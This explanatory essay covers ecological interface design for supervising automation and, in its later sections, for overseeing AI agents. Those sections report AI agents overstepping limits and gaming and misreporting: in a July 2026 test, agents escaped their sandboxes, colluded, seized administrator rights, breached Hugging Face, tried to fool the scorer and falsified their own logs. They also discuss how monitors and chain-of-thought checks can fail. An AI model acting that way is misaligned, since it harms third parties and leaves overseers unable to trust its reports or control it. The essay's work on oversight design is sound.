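The computer has to estimate the stall boundary by extrapolating from normal flight, so its predictions are least certain at the boundary. An aircraft that stalls at 90 knots uses only (90/150)², or 36%, of the maximum lift available at that speed when it flies level at 150 knots. The sensors can measure how the wing behaves in that condition, but not how it will behave near the stall. Ice, for example, can leave the lift almost unchanged in normal flight and still make the wing stall at a higher speed. The pilot could measure the new stall speed by slowing down until the aircraft begins to stall, but the display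 is supposed to prevent that.

### Drawing an uncertain boundary

Suppose the computer estimates that the wing has lost 30% of its maximum lift, but the true loss could be anywhere from 20% to 40%. The stall speed is then between 101 and 116 knots. A single line at 108 knots could be 7 knots too high or more than 8 knots too low, and it would not show the pilot that uncertainty.

One solution is to draw both ends of the range. For each plausible set of values θ, the computer calculates a safety envelope S(θ). It then finds the states that are in all of these envelopes and those that are in none of them:

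safe on every estimate = ⋂ S(θ)

unsafe on every estimate = everything outside ⋃ S(θ)

On every estimate in this example, speeds above 116 knots are safe from stalling and speeds below 101 knots are unsafe. The display can shade the speeds in between differently, and this band should narrow as the computer collects more data. In general, the formula still slightly overestimates the set of safe states, because recovering might require different control movements for different values of θ, and the pilot doesn't know which value is true.

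Drawing only the worst case could cause harm, though it would be simpler. If the designer assumes a stall speed of 116 knots and applies the usual factor of 1.3, the minimum approach speed becomes 151 knots instead of 117. With the same braking, stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the aircraft would need about two thirds more runway. On a short runway, the pilot may need to know how much of the margin comes from uncertainty about the ice and how much is the normal reserve.

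Pilots might also think they are allowed to use the uncertain band, as they might if a rule were drawn with a soft line. Fading the line avoids making the boundary look more precise than it is, but it can make changes harder to see. Seppelt and Lee suspected that the fading shape in their cruise control display had this problem.

Even a well-drawn band can be wrong if the real loss of lift lies outside the assumed range. The pilot then needs evidence that doesn't come from the same calculation. If the aircraft starts to shake from disturbed airflow well above the displayed stall speed, the pilot should distrust the display and speed up or lower the nose. This may be difficult, since research suggests that machine operators struggle to switch to a backup source when their usual instruments fail. Tests with pilots should include flights in which the displayed boundary is wrong, because flights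 with a correct one can't show whether pilots would notice an error.

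## Why do the results differ between studies?

Much of the variation comes from differences in how researchers tested the displays, including the work they simulated, the comparison display they chose, the practice they gave participants and the results they measured. An ecological display also changes several things at once, so even when it clearly helps, it can be hard to tell which change was responsible.

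### Physical laws and human intentions

Bennett and Flach (2019) reviewed experiments on ecological interface design in *Thirty-Plus Years of Refinement, Progress, and Potential*. They distinguish law-driven work, which is governed by physical laws (such as running a chemical plant), from intent-driven work, which is governed by people's intentions (such as searching for information). They conclude that the method has been "remarkably successful" at improving performance in law-driven work. Researchers have mostly ignored intent-driven work, so the review is not evidence that ecological displays help less there.

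There is reason to expect ecological interfaces to help less with searching a library catalogue than with running a process plant. A plant's mass balance holds for every operator on every shift, so a designer only has to work out once how to draw it. A person searching a catalogue may change their mind about what they want after seeing the first results, and no equation measures how well a book matches their needs.

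Some work that isn't governed by physical laws still involves relationships stable enough to display. *What does an ‘Ecological Interface’ look like?* (2018), an essay by one of the method's developers, describes a display for doctors that uses published statistical models of heart disease. The display shows a patient's overall risk and how much each value, such as cholesterol or blood pressure, contributes to it.

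King, Read and Salmon (2021), in *Clear and present danger?*, applied ecological interface design to risk management in aviation ground operations, where the risks depend heavily on procedures and people's decisions. Twenty-three participants compared the new display with one used by a large aviation company. They found the new display easier to use and less demanding, and both effects were large. But it didn't improve the accuracy of their decisions or their situation awareness.

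We would expect this if ecological displays help less when intentions govern the work. However, the display was also static, and participants answered a survey instead of controlling anything, so they got none of the feedback that a person running DURESS gets from adjusting a valve and watching the balance line move. We can't tell from this experiment which difference mattered, and with 23 people it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

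The distinction between systems governed by physical laws and those governed by people's intentions can't explain all the variation in results. Physical laws govern a nuclear power station, yet licensed operators benefited only partly from ecological interfaces.

### More information or a better picture?

Ecological displays usually add information and change its form at the same time. For one of the DURESS reservoirs, a designer could vary these separately:

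| | Shown as numbers | Shown as shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Level and temperature only | "Level 60%, 40 °C" | A column and a temperature scale |
| Flows and balances as well | "Inflow exceeds outflow by 3 kg/s" | Two flow bars joined by a leaning line |

Displays lower in the table show more information, while displays in the same row differ only in form. The main DURESS experiments compared a display close to those in the top row with the one in the bottom right-hand cell, so they measured the combined effect of adding information and changing its form.

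A company deciding whether to replace its screens may need to know only the combined effect of the new information and the shapes that display it. But if a printed line about inflow and outflow helps operators as much as the shapes do, the company could add that line and keep its old screens. A disappointing result is just as ambiguous, because a badly drawn shape could cancel the benefit of useful information.

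Some experiments help to separate the effect of how data are arranged from the effect of how much data a display contains. Hajdukiewicz and Vicente's experiment with altered scales showed that people were using the shapes, but it did not show that they would have done worse with numbers. Burns's comparison of power plant displays is better evidence that arrangement matters, because the most integrated display led to the best diagnoses but contained no more data than the others.

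### Separating the display from the controls

Ecological displays may also come with new controls, since Vicente and Rasmussen wanted operators to act directly on what they see. An experiment at Wright State University varied the display and the controls separately in a simulated flexible manufacturing system. Such a system is a group of computer-controlled machines that can switch between parts. Automation ran most of the simulated factory, while a human supervisor could change a machine's task or move an urgent part ahead in the queue.

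The researchers built four interfaces by combining two displays with two kinds of control:

- The graphical display showed production against its goals, with everything visible at once. The text display used only letters and numbers, left out the higher-level information, and made the supervisor switch between five views.
- With mouse control, the supervisor dragged a part to its new place. With keyboard control, the same move took seven steps, including choosing the part's present location, selecting the part and choosing its destination.

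Six graduate students each supervised 32 simulated ten-hour shifts, eight with each of four interfaces. The fully ecological interface, which had the graphical display and mouse control, performed better in 32 statistically significant comparisons. The other three performed better in a combined 28, none of them against the fully ecological interface.

The controls affected how people entered commands, and the display affected how well the factory ran. Of the 60 significant differences between interfaces, 19 concerned command entry. In 18 of these, only one of the two interfaces had mouse control, and that interface always did better. The other 41 concerned how well the factory ran. In 36 of these, only one interface had the graphical display, and that interface always did better.

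Mouse control also helped the students set priorities. With the fully ecological interface, they tended to move parts ahead before production fell behind, but with the other three they tended to act late. Students can't have lost production time directly because the keyboard was slower, since the simulation paused while they entered a command. The researchers think that people control a system better when seeing and acting form a continuous loop. Students may also have made fewer moves when each one took seven steps.

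This may be relevant to the nuclear simulator, where the ecological displays came without new controls. But the factory experiment did not separate the effect of the information from the effect of its form, because the text display lacked some of the information in the graphical one.

The number of significant differences also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the researchers calculated several measures from the same two production curves. A single bad shift could affect all of them. The six students had also taken part in an earlier version of the experiment.

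The factory result adds to the doubts about dividing work into law-driven and intent-driven types. Parts in a factory obey something like conservation of mass, since every part that enters must either leave or still be inside, but people set the production goals and due dates. Earlier researchers had seriously doubted that the method suited such factories, but it produced a clear benefit in this simulation.

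### The difficulty of the task and the choice of measures

The earlier version of the factory experiment produced a weaker result. Ten of its 11 significant differences favoured the ecological interface, but most measures showed no difference. The researchers suspected the task was too predictable, because the production goals were the same in all 20 runs. For the main experiment, they changed the goals every shift and gradually reduced the spare time.

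The result was clearer when the task was harder, which fits the theory, since people who can repeat a routine have little need to reason about constraints. But the researchers had also redesigned the comparison, and the students had more experience by then, so the clearer result may not be due to the harder task alone.

The results also depended on the choice of measures. In the main experiment, conventional measures of inventory and production showed seven significant differences, while measures borrowed from control engineering showed 20. In the earlier version, the conventional measures showed none and the control engineering measures showed ten.

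For example, suppose two supervisors each have a goal of 20 parts for a ten-hour shift, and both finish with 20. One makes two parts an hour throughout. The other makes one an hour for nine hours and then 11 in the last hour. After nine hours, the second supervisor is nine parts behind the first. This shortfall shows up in a measure of error over the whole shift, but not in the final total.

A more sensitive measure can reveal a real benefit. But researchers who try many measures are more likely to find a difference by chance, so they should choose the important ones beforehand.

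Researchers also choose which display to use for comparison. Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente acknowledged that some readers might consider their conventional display a straw man because it lacked some information, but replied that real control rooms often have such displays. The factory researchers defended their text interface in the same way, since their contacts at one modern factory described something similar. Comparing against such a display is a good way to test whether industry would gain from changing its screens, but this comparison doesn't show that an ecological display is better than a well-designed display of another kind.

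### How closely did the designers follow the method?

Two displays may both be called "ecological" even though their designers worked differently. In *Ecological interface design two decades on*, McIlroy and Stanton (2015) reviewed applications of the method since 1992. They found that 40% did not cite the levels of skills, rules and knowledge (SRK), although SRK is one of the method's two foundations, along with the abstraction hierarchy. Some of the 60% that did cite SRK may have made little use of it.

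A team that left out SRK still had to choose shapes, colours and a layout, and must have done so on other grounds. If people do well with the resulting display, the reason could be the analysis of the work domain or the designers' talent, and poor performance doesn't show that the analysis was unsound.

Even designers who follow the whole method can produce very different displays. *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* describes the method as a process for exploring a work domain and says the resulting displays have no characteristic form. One of its examples is a landing display that shows an aircraft's energy. An aircraft that is too high and too slow can trade height for speed by lowering its nose, and showing the energy makes the separate roles of the throttle and the control stick clearer. The idea came from engineers who had found that autopilots were more stable when they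 used energy, but most pilots doubted that showing it would help.

A good ecological display may depend on an insight that the design method cannot guarantee. Two teams could analyse the same plant and produce displays of different quality, and an experiment with one of those displays would test only that display. To test the method, researchers would have to give several design teams the same plant, ask half of them to use the method, and compare all the displays.

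Supporters can also blame a poor result on an incomplete analysis, as they did when pilots flew close to the terrain. They may be right in a particular case, but unless researchers agree beforehand on what a complete analysis includes, no experiment could count against the method.

### What remains when the display is taken away?

Studies also differ in the amount and kind of training. In *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces*, Borst, Visser and colleagues (2019) tested whether people who learn air traffic control with an ecological display do better when they later work without it.

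Sixteen aerospace students learned five rules for resolving conflicts, such as sending the slower aircraft behind the faster one. Half of them also trained with the solution space diagram, which shows why this rule works. There is usually more free space on the side that leads behind the faster aircraft, and reaching it takes only a small turn. On the second day of training, the researchers removed the diagram after a short recap. Everyone then practised and took the final test with an ordinary radar display.

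The test had five scenarios with three aircraft each. In two scenarios, the third aircraft made the learned rule unsuitable. The students thought aloud so that the researchers could see whether they were applying a rule or weighing several solutions against their goals. The researchers excluded one outlier from each group, leaving seven students in each.

| Final test, without the diagram | Trained with rules only | Trained with rules and the diagram |
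|---|---|---|
| Losses of separation | None | None |
| Chose the wrong aircraft when two crossed at right angles and the rule did not fit | 3 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Began by weighing solutions against goals | 4 of 35 trials | 11 of 35 trials |
| Extra distance flown | More in four of the five scenarios | Less in four of the five scenarios |

The groups did not differ significantly in how well or how quickly they recognised and resolved conflicts. The difference in distance was significant in the four scenarios. Students trained with rules only often waited longer before sending an aircraft back towards its exit, or never did. In the remaining scenario, several students trained with the diagram turned aircraft back too soon and sometimes had to correct the course.

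Borst and colleagues conclude that the diagram changed how the students thought, even after it was removed. They acknowledge that losing a familiar display may have confused the students, which would make their reasoning more laborious as well. The 35 trials in each group came from only seven people, so one or two reflective students could account for much of the difference. The analysis also depended on how well the students put their reasoning into words.

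The researchers found a benefit only because they measured distance and reasoning as well as whether the students resolved the conflicts. That benefit could help later, when a situation requires more than following a rule, but the experiment lasted only two half-days and can't show whether it would persist.

The students' earlier instruction may have mattered too. In the six-month DURESS study, participants had to discover how to use the display. Some did not reflect on what they saw and gained only shallow knowledge. A student can misuse the solution space diagram in the same way, by moving the arrow out of the triangle without asking why the triangle is there. This resolves the conflict but may send a slow aircraft in front of a fast one. Borst and colleagues taught the rules alongside the diagram to prevent such habits, and they conclude that ecological displays always require training.

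People also learn differently. Borst and colleagues cite evidence that "holists", who look for the overall picture first, pick up information from an ecological display more easily than "serialists", who work step by step.

### Misconceptions about the displays

Some disappointing results may come from mistaken expectations of ecological displays. Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek wrote *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* partly to correct misconceptions about the method. Mulder and colleagues reject one of these, that an ecological display is simple and easy to use and quickly turns novices into experts. They argue that complex work needs a complex display, and that experts make these displays for other experts. They also admit that the approach "easily fails" because the designer has to understand the work extremely well.

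If supporters are right, an experiment with untrained novices will underestimate the benefit. But much of the favourable evidence also comes from students. Supporters can't dismiss the unfavourable student results and keep the favourable ones unless they identify a relevant difference between the studies, such as the amount of practice.

According to the 2018 essay, ecological interface design aims to change how operators think, so a display need not match the way they already think. Interviews with operators are useful but usually not enough, as the doubts about the energy display illustrate. One reason experienced professionals do not benefit at once may be that they already have a way of thinking that works on most days.

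An ecological display can also be combined with automated advice. According to TU Delft's *About our Research*, the university's researchers build the same space of possible actions into both the display and the automation. A computer could then mark its recommended heading on the solution space diagram, where the controller could compare it with the alternatives.

### Who ran the studies?

A small number of connected researchers produced much of the evidence. Vicente worked on the DURESS experiments, and Borst, Mulder and van Paassen, all at Delft, took part in most of the experiments with pilots and air traffic displays. Bennett and Flach had both long worked on the method when they published their 2019 review of it. Flach also co-wrote the paper on misconceptions and, with van Paassen and colleagues, the paper explaining the solution space diagram.

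Researchers who have spent years on ecological interface design may get better results because they build better displays with it than newcomers would. They may also unintentionally choose tasks and comparisons that suit it. The results alone can't show which explanation is right.

Independent replication could help explain the differences, but most studies by other teams weren't replications. The DURESS experiments generally agree with one another, but they share an author and use versions of the same small plant. King and colleagues had no author in common with the DURESS or Delft groups, and neither did Seppelt and Lee, who studied a cruise control display. But both teams built new displays for different work, so their studies show how well the idea carries over to other fields without checking the original findings.

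McIlroy and Stanton urged researchers to report clearly how they had applied and adapted the method. Another team needs this information to derive its own comparable display. That team could also rerun the experiment using the original DURESS displays and tasks, with new participants and measures fixed in advance. If the benefit then shrank, the designers' skill could not be the reason, because the displays would be the same.

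## Can the approach be used to oversee AI systems?

Ecological interface design carries over most easily to AI that controls physical equipment, because an engineer can calculate the safety envelope from physics whether a person, an autopilot or a neural network is at the controls. An AI agent that works through software operates mostly under constraints that people have set, such as permissions and budgets. A display can show many of these constraints, but it can't measure what the agent is trying to do.

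### Satellites with a neural network at the controls

The US Air Force Research Laboratory ran a three-year programme on satellites that inspect or dock with other satellites. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes how a neural network, trained by trial and error in simulation, decides how a satellite should move and turn. Engineers can't check in advance how such a network will respond to every situation, so they use a method called run-time assurance, in which a separate program checks each command before the satellite carries it out and alters only the unsafe ones.

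One version makes the smallest change that keeps the satellite within its limits. The engineer writes each limit as a function h, which is positive inside the safety envelope and zero at its edge. A common form of the condition is

dh/dt ≥ −k × h

where k is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The satellite may approach the boundary quickly while it is far away, but it has to slow down as it gets closer, and it can't cross.

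Suppose a satellite must stay at least 10 m from another one and, to keep things simple, can set its closing speed v directly. With h = d − 10, where d is the distance in metres, and k = 0.02 per second, the condition becomes

v ≤ 0.02 × (d − 10)

The satellite may approach at up to 1 m/s when it is 60 m away and up to 0.5 m/s at 35 m. If the network outputs 0.8 m/s at 35 m, the program sends 0.5 m/s instead.

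Since the program enforces the boundary, the human supervisor's main tasks are to set the limits and to notice when the program intervenes. Hobbs and colleagues designed an interface for this that lets operators switch constraints on or off, set their values, and drag them into order of priority. The constraints include distance from other satellites, speed, temperature, battery charge and fuel use. A help card explains each constraint with a drawing, and a timeline marks when the program intervened and why. Operators can also compare predicted paths before choosing one, and can override the network with their own commands.

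The interface has much in common with an ecological display, although its designers based it on the three-level model of transparency from military research. One weakness is that its list of constraints presents rules and physical limits in the same way. Relaxing a precautionary speed limit gives up some safety margin, which may be reasonable, but switching off the battery constraint doesn't change how much power the satellite needs.

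When Hobbs and colleagues described the interface, nobody yet knew whether it helped operators. They had built a prototype with advice from US Space Force personnel, but the screens in the paper are mock-ups, and they left operator studies to future work. Those studies would need to test, for example, whether the timeline helps people recognise that a network is in a situation it was not trained for.

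In the programme's experiments on the networks themselves, those trained with the safety program running came to depend on it in risky situations, unless the training penalised each intervention. Similarly, in Gibson and Crooks's account, drivers use up the extra margin that better brakes give them. The timeline could help operators spot a network that depends on the safety program, because it would show frequent interventions even if the satellite never broke a limit.

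### Laboratories run by AI

*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes safety boundaries for self-driving laboratories, where AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. A language model can write a procedure in which every command is valid but the result is dangerous, for example because it adds chemicals in the wrong order. The framework therefore defines a safety envelope from limits on temperature, pressure and the positions of robot arms, all of which the laboratory must satisfy at once. Before a robot moves, software simulates the step and checks the whole path, because a reactor might end at a safe 60 °C but pass through an unsafe 120 °C on the way.

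Some of these limits are harder to establish than a satellite's. A manufacturer can state how much pressure a vessel will bear, but predicting whether two substances will react dangerously depends on what chemists already know. A laboratory that searches for new materials will often work with the substances chemists know least about.

The framework has six levels of autonomy. It suggests moving from continuous human monitoring to autonomy within fixed limits only after an incident-free record, typically of hundreds of operations. Such a record is weak protection against rare events. A laboratory with a 1% chance of an incident in each operation would still have about a 5% chance of completing 300 in a row without one.

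*Safe-SDL* also warns that too much data reduces an operator's attention, and recommends interfaces that highlight anomalies and hide routine information. This conflicts with Vicente and Rasmussen's approach because software can highlight only the anomalies it recognises. A designer might keep the balances on screen in muted colours and show known anomalies in bright ones, but would have to test this compromise on operators.

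### What constrains a software agent?

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits a program's files, runs commands, and may install or publish software. Its constraints are mostly intentional: which files and accounts it may use, what work the user has authorised, how much it may spend, and which actions need approval. Much of this work is what Bennett and Flach call intent-driven, and they found little research on ecological displays for work of that kind.

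A designer can still describe the code, computers, accounts and people that the agent affects as an abstraction hierarchy. One possible version looks like this:

| Level | For a coding agent | Can software measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | The change the user wants, without harm to others | Partly; tests cover only what someone thought to specify |
| Abstract function | Flows of money, data and authority | Money and data, mostly; authority only where someone has recorded it |
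| Generalized function | Reading, editing, testing, installing, communicating, publishing | Mostly, though one action can serve several functions |
| Physical function | Tools, accounts and network connections, and what each allows | Yes, if the inventory is complete |
| Physical form | The particular machines, files and addresses | Yes |

The agent's intent does not appear in the table because the hierarchy describes the controlled system, and the agent is the controller. No instrument measures intent, so a supervisor has to infer it from the agent's actions and any reasoning it writes down.

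A supervisor can check an agent's data flow with something close to a mass balance. Agents often work in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems. If all the sandbox's traffic passes through one gateway, the amount of data the gateway records should match the total transfers in the agent's log. Suppose the log lists 40 megabytes and the gateway records 55. The other 15 might be harmless overhead or a transfer missing from the log. As with a leaking reservoir, the supervisor can see a discrepancy that needs explaining.

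This balance is less dependable than a physical one, which relies on conservation of mass, a law that applies even when there is a leak. It holds only while the gateway is the only way out and its counter works, and an agent may find another way out.

Reversibility gives the designer something like a safety envelope, the set of states from which people can still undo the damage. Suppose a company can tolerate losing a database for 30 minutes, and restoring it from a backup takes 20. If an agent deletes the database, staff have 10 minutes to notice and start the restoration, so an alert that takes half an hour to reach them is too late.

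Some actions can't be undone. If an agent publishes a password, the company can cancel it but can't recover data that someone has already copied. A display could show how long each action would remain reversible and require approval before any that can't be reversed.

### What could a display have shown before the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. The agents were running in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August.

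*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had tasks with no valid solution and were looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned task. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI set the dates METR could investigate and could remove confidential information from the report.

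The test's limits were clear enough to display: no direct internet access, no contact between agents, and one specified weakness to exploit in each task. A display of these limits could have revealed some violations more easily than others.

| What happened | Could a scope display have shown it? |
|---|---|
| Agents exchanged messages through a service they were allowed to use | Only if it showed what the service was for, as well as who had access |
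| Agents gained administrator rights | Yes, with reliable records from outside the affected service |
| Agents reached the internet | Yes, if it monitored the route they used |
| Agents wanted to fool the scorer | No; this appeared only in their reasoning |

The messages show why a list of permissions isn't enough. According to OpenAI, agents first communicated using access it had given them for installing software, without exploiting a flaw. Each permission was valid, much as the pressurizer gauge at Three Mile Island was accurate. The agents broke a higher-level constraint by working together when they were supposed to work separately. A display organised by function might have shown many agents using a software store to exchange information.

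Staff did receive warnings, and OpenAI describes how they responded:

| Date | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to agents using the service to exchange messages and reach other systems | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken administrator control of the service | Took it offline and fixed the known weaknesses; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
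| 19 July | Unusual activity involving internal accounts | Investigated, found the link to Hugging Face the next day, and stopped the test |

The breach took place between 11 and 13 July. Staff had already learned that agents were communicating and had taken control of a service, so a display that only reported these facts might not have changed the outcome. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for responding did not recognize the significance of the messages. Signs of hacking may also have looked normal during a hacking test. A display could have helped by distinguishing attacks on the assigned target from attacks on anything else.

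The staff also needed a rule for when to stop, because noticing a problem did not ensure that they responded correctly. In the air traffic trial, people likewise noticed faulty advice but still accepted much of it. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most serious alerts to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

We already know which signals mattered in this incident, so designing a display for it is easy. A fair test would use incidents the designer had not seen.

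### Thousands of actions at machine speed

The agents sent 70,000 messages and files over about five days, or nearly 600 an hour, so anyone trying to read them all would have had about six seconds for each. The records of what individual agents thought and did were far longer, often many millions of tokens (word fragments). A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words of English, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

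A supervisor therefore needs summaries. Software can count messages, connections and spending fairly reliably, but summarising what the messages mean is harder. METR gave much of this work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents made serious mistakes: one left out a large amount of data while preparing a graph, another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets, and a third described a deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive. METR could not rule out that some of the agents had deliberately misled it.

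A supervisor's display would have the same problem if it relied on AI summaries. Random sensor noise at least makes a balance line shake, but a mistaken summary can read as smoothly as a correct one.

Automatic limits are another way to deal with speed. As in the satellite programme, software could immediately block forbidden connections or excessive spending, while a person sets the limits and reviews the interventions. A second AI model could check actions that are harder to classify. OpenAI already offers such a system with its coding agent. In preliminary experiments on records of the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This result comes from OpenAI itself, and it doesn't show how often the system would interrupt harmless work.

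### Agents that interfere with the monitor

Unlike a faulty flow meter, some of these agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR examined roughly 1,300 records and found that about 7% contained falsified entries, which did not accurately show what the agent had run. These were small and obvious tests, though METR acknowledges that it could have missed subtler ones.

OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, since OpenAI supplied the records that METR examined. The two organizations may mean different things by "logs", but their reports don't resolve the disagreement.

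The earlier research on faulty automation suggests that giving the supervisor data that doesn't come from the automation could partly solve the problem. A record kept by the underlying computer could appear next to the agent's own account, with any mismatch marked. OpenAI says it is adding such sensors, along with several independent controls on network traffic. But some agents in the incident took control of the machines beneath their sandboxes, so the independent record must be kept where even a successful attack on those machines can't reach it.

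### Can supervisors trust a model's written reasoning?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. This "chain of thought" is the closest thing a supervisor has to a measurement of intent. In METR's data on the July incident, the chains of thought of at least 20% of the agents clearly expressed interest in tampering with their records. The agents didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning, perhaps because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought.

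OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made the estimate after the incident, and it says that hindsight helped it search past records for this kind of behaviour. If the monitor also benefited from hindsight, it may do worse on an incident that looks different.

Cases in which agents wrote down their plans can't show how often other agents acted on plans they didn't write down. Agents might also write less openly if their training rewarded reasoning that looked harmless. Like the pressurizer gauge, an agent's written reasoning may be useful only under certain conditions, and the supervisor needs to know whether those conditions still hold. A display should therefore keep the agent's reasoning separate from measured facts, such as which connections the agent opened.

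### Who has proposed ecological design for AI?

*Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) lists ecological interface design among several remedies for the problems people have with AI that writes text and code. The paper argues that such tools turn users from producers into evaluators, as earlier automation turned pilots into monitors. Programmers, for example, have trouble judging suggested code when they can't tell which parts of their own work the tool has used.

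The paper brings together earlier research and does not test an ecological display. Many of the studies it cites involved early coding assistants that suggested code while a programmer worked, which is a different task from supervising hundreds of agents that run for days.

*Bring Buttons Back* (Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues, 2026) also draws on Gibson's ideas, though it does not use Vicente and Rasmussen's method. It proposes physical controls that move or resist according to the state of the system. For example, a button that connects a generator to the power grid could become easier to press as the two synchronize, so the operator would feel the constraint in the control. The designers have built early prototypes but have not shown that they work better than ordinary controls.

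None of these proposals includes an experiment comparing one group supervising AI agents with an ecological display to another using a conventional one. Such an experiment could give both groups the same recorded runs, some harmless and some with violations, and count correct and mistaken decisions to stop an agent. Some runs should contain falsified records, to test whether people notice when the display is wrong.

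### What will European law require?

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as lifts and toys. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026, including that year's amendments.

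The people responsible for oversight must also be able to stop or override the system, as IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains. The Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address how a system's design and the setting in which people use it cause this bias. The cruise control experiment supports their concern about design, since drivers braked sooner when the display showed what the automation could not do.

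Even a good display mainly gives the supervisor knowledge, which is only part of what oversight needs. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) names four conditions: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the right intentions. The supervisor also needs a stop control that works quickly enough and an employer who accepts that some stops will turn out to be unnecessary.

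Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, so it will not apply to every coding agent. An agent that changes the control software of a power station might qualify, while one that edits an ordinary website probably would not.
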